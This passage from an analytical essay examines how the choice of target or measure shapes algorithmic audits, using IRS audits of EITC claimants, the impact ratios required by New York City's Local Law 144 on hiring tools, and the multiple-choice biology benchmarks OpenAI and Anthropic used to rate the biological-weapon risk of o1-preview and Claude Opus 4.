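The reversal happens because the two targets select returns with different mistakes. When the researchers ranked returns by the true amount of wrongly claimed credits, 80% of those selected included a dependant, usually a child, who did not qualify. When they ranked by true total under-reporting, only 27% did, and 86% had under-reported business income. Black claimants made mistakes about dependants more often (on an estimated 27% of returns, against 16% for others), but were less common among those who under-reported the most business income. Elzayn and colleagues point to the rules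 on dependants as one likely reason Black claimants made more of these mistakes. A person cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if he helps to support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

Prediction errors widened the gap further. The difference between Black and other claimants' audit rates was 1.08 percentage points when returns were selected by the true amounts of wrongly claimed credits, 1.75 points by the predicted amounts, and 1.96 points in the IRS's real audits. The health-care algorithm predicted its own label about equally well for both groups, but the tax model did not. Among claimants whom a ranking by true amounts would not have selected, it selected 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others. A fairness auditor who accepted wrongly claimed credits as the right target could therefore still have objected to the model. In the IRS's own system,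 missing birth records may be part of the cause, because the IRS uses them to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's details were missing for 54% of returns on which Black taxpayers claimed children, compared with 37% for others.

Audit rates would also be unequal if the IRS selected returns by the predicted amount of under-reported tax. It would audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Anyone who thinks fairness requires equal rates should reject both targets, but someone who thinks audits should focus on where the most tax is unpaid has a good reason to accept this disparity and not the first.

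### Whether people under-report, or how much

The choice between predicting an error and predicting its size also affects how audits are distributed across incomes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using the same random audits, but for taxpayers in general. The share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest in the top tenth. But among models trained to predict whether someone had under-reported, the more flexible and accurate ones shifted audits further towards people with low and middle incomes.

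An invented example shows how this can happen. Among 1,000 poorer taxpayers, ten have a 95% chance of an error and the rest have a 10% chance. Among 1,000 richer taxpayers, everyone has a 50% chance. Errors are far more common among the richer taxpayers, but an agency that has time for only ten audits and ranks people by their chance of an error will pick ten poorer taxpayers. A more accurate model makes this more likely because it is better at finding the near-certain cases. If a poorer person's error is worth $1,000 and a richer person's is worth $20,000, the expected value is at most $950 for a poorer taxpayer and $10,000 for a richer one, so an agency that ranks by expected dollars will pick ten richer taxpayers instead.

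In the real data, predicting the amount of underreported tax shifted audits substantially towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue. The random audits also miss some evasion by the rich, so the case for auditing them may be stronger than it appears.

The lesson applies less clearly to race. In their working paper, Elzayn and colleagues listed minimising the no-change rate among the policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, and Accounting Today reported their suggestion that the IRS predict the amount of under-reporting instead. The more cautious 2024 version compared models that predict whether there is an error with models that predict the amount. Predicting errors raised Black claimants' audit rate relative to others' when the target was any under-reporting, but had the opposite effect when the target was only wrongly claimed credits. The 2024 version concludes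 that this choice does not explain the disparity, because the IRS concentrates on credits.

### The case for pursuing credits

The agency's practice has a reasonable defence, starting with cost. The IRS can usually check a claim about a child through letters and documents, whereas checking a business's income takes a skilled examiner much longer. On average, it spent about $23 of examiners' time on an EITC audit of a return without substantial business income and $370 on one with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the agency closed about 626,000 audits of individuals in the 2022 fiscal year, 85% of them by post.

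In the simulation, audits targeting credits took $13 million of examiners' time and found $2.3 billion, or about $177 for every dollar spent, compared with about $31 for audits targeting predicted total under-reporting. Black and colleagues also found that maximising the return on audit costs put nearly all audits on lower-income taxpayers. But a high average yield is a poor reason to refuse other profitable audits. Moving from credits to total under-reporting would cost another $121 million a year and find another $1.8 billion, about $15 for each extra dollar. With a much less favourable estimate of examiners' hours, the figure is still about $6.

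These figures cover tax that examiners find, not tax that the government collects, and leave out the cost of appeals and court cases. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used fuller accounts of costs and revenue in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. They estimated that another dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. They compared income groups, not kinds of EITC audit, but their results also undermine the idea that cheap audits of poorer people are the best use of additional money.

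Staff shortages are a stronger defence, at least in the short run. The think tank ITEP (2023) calculated that between 2010 and 2021 the IRS's enforcement budget fell by about a quarter after inflation and its number of revenue agents fell by 40%. Under the predicted total target, the share of selected EITC returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the agency could not staff that many difficult audits at once. When Elzayn and colleagues held business returns to their actual share of EITC audits, the total target selected more Black claimants than it did without that limit, but still fewer than the credit target did. So a shortage of examiners explains only part of the difference between the targets.

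The IRS can also cite federal law, which requires agencies to measure improper payments. By official estimates, about a quarter of EITC spending is improper. The requirement effectively sets a minimum number of random research audits, but it does not specify how many ordinary audits of EITC returns the IRS must make or what those audits should look for. The high audit rate dates from a political bargain in 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to keep funding the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. A government may reasonably worry more about money it pays out wrongly than about tax it fails to collect. If so, wrongly claimed credits are its actual target, not a proxy for missing tax, but it should defend that priority as a choice.

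### What the IRS acknowledged and changed

Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, acknowledged the problem in letters to Congress and announced that the agency would shift enforcement towards high-income taxpayers, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. The agency's 2023 operating plan included the same shift. Elzayn and colleagues add that the IRS planned to study whether it could check more business deductions by post, which would make audits under the total target cheaper. Auditing fewer poor people reduces the number of Black taxpayers audited, but does not by itself change how the agency ranks EITC claimants for audit.

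GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the IRS selects refundable-credit audits and made six recommendations. One was to exclude default audits, those in which the taxpayer never replies, when calculating the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. If a taxpayer does not answer an audit conducted by mail, the IRS generally disallows the claim, so the audit looks like a success even if the taxpayer was entitled to the credit. Elzayn and colleagues note that nonresponse is more common among Black taxpayers. Counting it as proof of error will therefore overstate Black taxpayers' errors more than those of other taxpayers.

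The 2025 journal article repeats the estimate of 2.9 to 4.7 times, which is based on 2014 returns. The researchers found similar gaps in other tax years up to 2018. Those returns predate the changes Werfel announced, so the estimate cannot show whether the gap was narrower in 2025 or 2026.

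## New York City's hiring law: an outcome fixed by regulation

The IRS could choose which mistakes its audits should look for. Employers in New York City who screen job applicants with software have less freedom, because the city's Local Law 144 prescribes how an auditor must check that software for bias. The law was enacted in 2021 and has been enforced since 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Every audit measures the same outcome, which is how often the software favours applicants from each group.

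### What the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" and is enforced by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines these tools as programs that make predictions about candidates or classify them, using methods in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter. A program counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. If two employers use the same résumé-scoring program, the law may therefore require an audit only from the one that gives the score more weight than any other criterion.

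An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

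### The impact ratio

If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. If it gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. In both cases the auditor then divides by the highest rate that any group achieved:

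$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection or scoring rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection or scoring rate of any group}}$$

The auditor does this for each of the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, which makes 23 ratios in all.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 30 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employers usually compare this ratio with 0.8, because federal agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of a discriminatory effect. But the New York law sets no minimum ratio. Wright and colleagues quote the city's guidance to employers: "the law does not require any specific actions based on the results".

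The formula for scores can also miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic choice because employers set their own cut-offs.

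One worked example in the city's rules is an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The department presents the table of results as a model of correct reporting and does not comment on the ratio. It also does not ask what culture fit is, or whether people who have more of it do the job better.

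### What a good ratio can hide

Like other comparisons of selection rates, the impact ratio uses no outcome data, so a tool can do well on it without predicting anything.

A vendor's tool could ignore the applications and give everyone a random score. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, about half of each sex would score above the median, and the impact ratio would be above 0.9 about 98% of the time. With 20 men and 20 women, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.8 about a third of the time. So a worthless tool will usually look fair when the groups are large, and will often look biased by chance when they are small.

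New York City's rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of published audit reports relied on test data, and that in some cases the applicants' scores came from a standard random-number function. Other test data gave every group the same selection rate. Audits based on either kind of data can't show how the tool treats real people.

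Real scores can be poor measures too. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app and received six out of nine for her English after answering entirely in German. If the app were equally inaccurate for all groups, its impact ratios could still be excellent.

A tool trained on biased records can also get a perfect ratio. Suppose a company trains one on supervisors' ratings of past employees, and the supervisors rated men mostly on their work but women mostly on how agreeable they were. At first the tool selects fewer women, so the vendor adjusts it until the selection rates are equal.

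| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would do the job well | 40 | 40 |
| Applicants selected | 40 | 40 |
| Selected applicants who would do the job well | 32 | 16 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sexes. But a man who would do the job well has an 80% chance of selection, and an equally good woman has a 40% chance. Forty women drawn at random would also include 16 good ones on average, so for women the tool does no better than random selection. The employer would struggle to discover this from its own records, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and it judges the people it hires by the same slanted ratings.

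The required audit also leaves out age and disability. In 2023 a tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit alleging that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A New York bias audit would have divided those applicants only by sex and race. A video-interview tool that marked down people with speech impairments could still have perfect ratios. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) studied the public comments on the draft rules and, according to Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying helped keep these characteristics out.

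### The federal guidelines of 1978

Federal agencies had already built a procedure around the same calculation. Under the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, a low ratio starts an inquiry. A section heading in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) states the principle: "Procedure Having Adverse Impact Constitutes Discrimination Unless Justified". To justify a selection procedure, an employer needs evidence that it is valid for the job, such as a study showing that people with higher test scores later do better work. The guidelines also call on employers to consider suitable alternatives.

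The city's department says its calculations are consistent with the federal section on adverse impact, but it did not adopt the sections on validity. In the earlier example, where the tool selected 40% of men and 30% of women, the federal guidelines would call for evidence that the tool picks better workers. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different authority has to enforce them.

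The federal approach also has gaps. It calls for validity evidence only when there is a disparity, so an employer using the random-number tool would usually not have to provide any. An employer could also "validate" the tool in the table against the same supervisors' ratings that made it biased. But the employer would at least have to state which outcome it used to measure good work, and a court or an applicant's lawyer could then challenge that choice.

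### The case for a fixed measure

Requiring everyone to use the same simple measure has advantages. Unlike the two sides in the COMPAS dispute, an auditor in New York cannot choose a flattering definition of fairness, because the rules set the formula. The formula needs only two counts per group, so readers can check the arithmetic and, in principle, compare one employer with another or one year with the next.

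The lack of an outcome label is also partly a strength, because the ratio doesn't depend on an employer's incomplete and possibly biased records of performance. When the auditor uses real records, the ratio also describes what happened to real applicants. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research institute Data & Society, described the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

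These are good reasons to use the ratio as a first check, but not as evidence that a tool is fair. They also depend on auditors applying the formula consistently, which many have not done. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so a correctly calculated impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

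The result of a fixed formula can also be manipulated through the data that go into it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an audit may exclude particular periods if it discloses the choice. An employer can rely on an audit that pools records from many companies, even if few of the records are its own. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit, and found that several employers' audits of the same vendor's tools had identical results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists data reliability among the problems they met.

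### How employers responded

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about less skilled work.

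We cannot tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a tool, might have decided that its tool has too little influence on decisions for the law to cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

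Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, and the auditors among them said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

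Employers have a clear motive to withhold bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a private plaintiff sue. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines total at most $547,500 a year, much less than a lawsuit could cost. They could not prove that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, but the pattern is what one would expect if employers were doing so. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

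Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This share is much higher than in the earlier study, mostly because it counts audits instead of ratios. If each of an audit's 23 ratios independently had the earlier study's chance of being below 0.8, about 2.3%, then about 40% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

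Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and several audits had far more applicants of unknown background than of known background. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

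$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of them selected, and there are another 100 applicants whose group is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anything from 25% to 75%. In audits that disclosed how many applicants had an unknown group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

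Vendors and auditors still drew broad conclusions. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The law may have had more effect on whether employers use these tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had done the same. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for the human recruiters who take over.

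### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's own summary (reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The students had met the same obstacle two years earlier.

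The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts many of the bias audits, so stricter enforcement would bring it business. More employers may publish their ratios, but they still won't have to show that a tool identifies good workers.

The city does not appear to have amended the law in 2026. The department's page on automated employment decision tools links only to the 2021 law and its rule. Illinois has taken a different approach, with amendments to its Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026. They require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

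## Multiple-choice biology tests and the risk ratings of two models

Developers of frontier AI models have far more freedom than auditors in New York, because they choose which biology tests to give a model and decide what the scores mean. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview after concluding that it could not enable novices to make a biological weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give novices significant help in making one. Both companies had used questions from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests, among other evidence.

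### What it takes to rule out a danger

OpenAI's conclusion relied on rule-out tests. The idea is that a model that fails an easier task can't do the dangerous one either. This works only if the test is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. A model that cannot find the mistake in a student's laboratory notes probably cannot coach a novice through months of work on a virus. A model that finds the mistake may still be unable to coach the novice, because coaching takes many other skills.

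Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could give dangerous help. They use an easy test that 95% of dangerous models would pass, along with 60% of harmless ones. If *D* means that the model is dangerous, the chances after the test are

$$P(D \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 3\%$$

$$P(D \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 28\%$$

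A fail cuts the estimated risk from 20% to 3%, but a pass raises it only to 28%, so a low score on an easy test is more informative than a high one. A harder test would make a pass more worrying, but it would also make a fail less reassuring, because more of the dangerous models would fail.

### OpenAI's rating of o1-preview

In 2024, OpenAI's framework rated biological risk as low, medium, high or critical. Medium meant that a model could help experts recreate a known threat, and high meant that it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, to create one. OpenAI had committed to releasing only models whose risk, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower.

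OpenAI (2024) gave o1-preview a medium rating in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The company said the model could help experts plan a biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because "creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace."

OpenAI had no laboratory results to support this. It was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the meantime, it used two sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench (ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios) as "an early indicator". It used a third set, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up from practice and colleagues but rarely write down.

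| Test | o1-preview's score | Experts' score | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? | Clearly failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | about 79% | Probably | No |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge questions | 67–69% | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 36–39% | about 60% | No | Yes |

None of the three meets both conditions.

ProtocolQA comes closest to being a suitable rule-out test. Each of its 108 questions presents a laboratory procedure with an error introduced or a detail removed, and asks how to fix the result. Choosing the right fix from a list is probably easier than helping a beginner who can't say what went wrong, so a low score would suggest that a model can't give that help. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. FutureHouse, the research organisation that built LAB-Bench, had found that experts with internet access scored about 79%. With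 108 questions, a gap of two points is well within chance, so the model was roughly level with the experts. The system card reported the 81% without the experts' score.

On BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36%, against an estimated 38% for experts. GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA (53% and 48%) but were further apart on BioLP-bench (17% and 7%), which suggests that the two tests may not measure the same skill.

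Scores on the Gryphon questions are harder to judge because the questions are secret. OpenAI describes them as obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or has not tried the procedure. Its stated aim is to test whether models can answer them as well as experts, but it reports no expert score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 69% is a pass or a fail. A perfect score may also be impossible if some questions contain errors. When reviewers checked the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge test, they found only 43% of them free of errors. OpenAI also wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on the Gryphon set, but the scores were 69.1% and 66.7%, and the version of o1-preview with full safety training scored the same as GPT-4o.

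Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests that o1-preview clearly failed. The questions describe multi-step work with pieces of DNA and ask about the product, such as how long the final strand should be. Experts typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each question, use specialised software and get about 60% right, while guessing would yield about 20%. Before its final safety training, o1-preview got 13 of 33 questions right, or 39%. With so few questions, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%, still below the experts' 60%.

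However, this test is hard in ways that coaching a novice may not be. FutureHouse designed it to see whether AI could help professional biologists with research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks, paid for both this test and ProtocolQA. Some biological threats involve no cloning, so a model could fail every question and still help someone with one of those threats. The model also had to solve each problem in one attempt without the experts' software, whereas an attacker could use the software and ask for help with one step at a time.

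How much difference the software would have made is uncertain. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a joint exercise by the government institutes US AISI and UK AISI in December 2024, found that the full o1 model did better on biology questions when it had bioinformatics tools, particularly on questions about DNA and protein sequences. But in an earlier American pilot that included o1-preview, similar tools had no clear effect on the cloning questions.

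Other results in OpenAI's system card suggested that the model could do more than its rating implied. Forty-four biology experts compared its answers to long questions about creating biological threats with some of the best answers by human experts who had used the internet. A version of o1-preview without the final safety training won 72% of the comparisons on accuracy and 74% on how easily someone could carry out the instructions in a laboratory. OpenAI rated the risk medium rather than low because it treated such results as evidence that the model could help experts. Instructions that experts find easier to follow might also help a beginner, but the evaluators only read the instructions, so the result does not show that a beginner could have followed them.

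Some evidence also supported OpenAI's position. Models that OpenAI connected to a computer could not reliably complete tasks that laboratory assistants do online. External scientists found that o1-preview left out warnings about explosion hazards and suggested unsuitable containers for chemicals. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that o1-preview could run a laboratory project by itself, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could coach a person.

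OpenAI could reply that its conclusion did not depend on the scores, because nobody learns to handle a pipette by reading, and a novice might fail even with a model that answered every question correctly. That may well have been true in 2024. But if novices fail for lack of hands-on skill, the multiple-choice results were not evidence for the rating, and OpenAI had not yet run the laboratory trials needed to test whether a model's advice could make up for that lack.

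### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason for caution. Its safety policy set protections for each of several AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model was over this threshold. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, quote the company as calling this "a precautionary and provisional action", taken because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

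Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations of Opus 4. One was closer to real uplift than any multiple-choice test, because it measured people as well as the model. It tested how much the model improved written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with what people could produce using only the internet. The people with only the internet scored 25% on average. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of that score:

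$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{score with the model}}{\text{score with the internet alone}}$$

According to Ho and Berg, the threshold for "significant additional risk" was an uplift of five times, which would require a score of 125% given the baseline score of 25%. If the marking scale stopped at 100%, the greatest possible uplift was four times, and no model could have reached the threshold however much it helped. The threshold makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of the scale nor the marking scheme. Ho and Berg accept that the marking scheme might have given away dangerous information, but it is hard to see how the maximum score could have done so.

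Anthropic also said that it was unsure how uplift in such a trial translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. The trial would therefore have been weak evidence for declaring a model safe. Anthropic's decision is easier to defend because it did not depend on the trial being accurate. A developer that adds safeguards unless it can rule out the danger will be more cautious when its test is vague.

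The drawback is that developers may restrict models that pose no additional danger. As models improve, even those that would not help a novice at all will pass every easy test, and a developer that applied Anthropic's reasoning strictly would have to restrict them too. Safeguards cost money and can block legitimate biologists. Ho and Berg nonetheless judged that Anthropic was largely justified, while concluding that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These judgements are compatible because the tests had not shown that the models were safe either.

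The two companies' decisions are not perfectly comparable. Opus 4 came out eight months after o1-preview, by which time models had improved at biology, and it went through more tests. Anthropic had released an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, without ASL-3 protections because it did not reach even the company's most conservative biological thresholds. OpenAI might also have been more cautious about a stronger model. Still, o1-preview matched experts on the best of OpenAI's three rule-out tests, and by Anthropic's later standard that should have been enough to prevent OpenAI from ruling out the danger.

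Other developers published less. Ho and Berg examined eight companies and found that automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered the evaluations of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 models less comprehensive than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. As of June 2025, they had found no information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Outsiders could not tell whether these companies had run no tests or had not published the results, as with the missing audits in New York.

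### What the common biology tests ask

Ho and Berg found that developers used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with agreed answers) more than any others. One of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, covering knowledge that could be useful for making weapons. Its creators wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" this knowledge, and multiple-choice questions suit that purpose because they test whether a model still has the facts. But Ho and Berg thought the questions often resembled a science quiz, and an attacker can look up textbook facts, so the benchmark is a poor measure of uplift.

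LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work. Besides ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, it has sections on interpreting figures and on DNA and protein sequences. FutureHouse designed it to test whether AI systems could be useful research assistants, not whether they could help with weapons. Ho and Berg doubt that the errors planted in ProtocolQA's procedures resemble the mistakes people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could read the correct published procedure. This objection makes low scores, as well as high ones, weaker evidence about risk, because a model that cannot spot a planted error might still be useful to someone who has the right instructions and needs help with something else.

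The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, was designed with dangerous skills in mind. Its questions, often with an image, describe problems that arise in practical work with viruses, and the test-taker must identify what went wrong. It includes only questions that matter in practice and whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

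Part of the reason for this low score is the format, in which a test-taker has to identify every correct statement in a list. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22$$

So an expert can score 22% while being right about most of the individual statements. Models are scored by the same rule, so this doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But a score of 40%, for example, would not show that a model gives bad advice 60% of the time.

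Models quickly overtook the experts, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers tacit knowledge that matters for creating animal viruses, but they are sceptical of inferring uplift from this kind of test.

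Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons raise two objections that written tests cannot settle. The first is that some tacit knowledge is physical, acquired by repeating a procedure until it works, so a model cannot pass it on in words. The second is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think sceptics may overstate them. Expert virologists do not seem to rank physical know-how far above other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. A model that gave one of those people the missing knowledge could be dangerous even if it were useless to a true beginner.

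### Questions that no longer separate models

By June 2025, WMDP and LAB-Bench were also close to saturation, meaning that models score too high for a test to distinguish them. In the invented example above, 60% of harmless models passed the test. If every model passes instead, a pass leaves the estimated risk at its initial 20%. Saturation therefore removes a test's main use, which was to clear models that failed it, and does not make a pass evidence of danger.

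Psychologists have a method for finding out which questions are still useful. Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each question and how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply it separates people or models near that difficulty. Take two models with abilities of 4 and 5, and let *a* be 1. On questions of difficulty 0, they will get about 98% and 99% right, so even 100 such questions would barely distinguish them. On questions of difficulty 4.5, they will get about 38% and 62% right, and the stronger model will be obvious.

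*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied this method to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It found that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict how models would perform, so most of the questions added little to the ranking of models.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used the method on biology tests relevant to both medicine and weapons to find out what models had become able to do. They reported that many of the tasks were no longer informative, but that a group of harder ones still separated the best models. Recent models had improved mainly on these harder tasks, so a benchmark's average score could hide much of the progress.

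Ellison and colleagues describe the difficult tasks as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", so the link to risk is a hypothesis. Item response theory can show that a question separates strong models from weak ones, but not that it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A question about an obscure enzyme might distinguish strong models from weak ones very well and have nothing to do with making a weapon. To establish the link to danger, someone would have to compare the scores with an outcome outside the test, such as how people perform in a laboratory.

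Developers often respond to saturation by making a test harder or changing its format, and ProtocolQA shows how much the format matters. OpenAI now uses an open-ended version, in which the model has to write its own answer. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 43.8% on it, compared with 54% for experts. Almost a year and a half earlier, o1-preview had outscored experts on the multiple-choice version. Choosing from a list probably made o1-preview look more capable than it was, and it would probably have failed the open-ended version. That is much more likely than OpenAI's models having got worse at laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview may therefore have been correct even though its published test did not support that conclusion.

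Changing the format may only delay saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a statistical study of many benchmarks, found that saturation was most consistently related to a benchmark's age and number of questions. It found no strong effect of task format after adjusting for other factors.

### The tests and ratings of late 2026

OpenAI no longer claims that its leading models are below the threshold that decided o1-preview's rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats all three models in the family as High for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. By then OpenAI was using the cautious rating routinely, whereas Anthropic had described its protections for Opus 4 as provisional.

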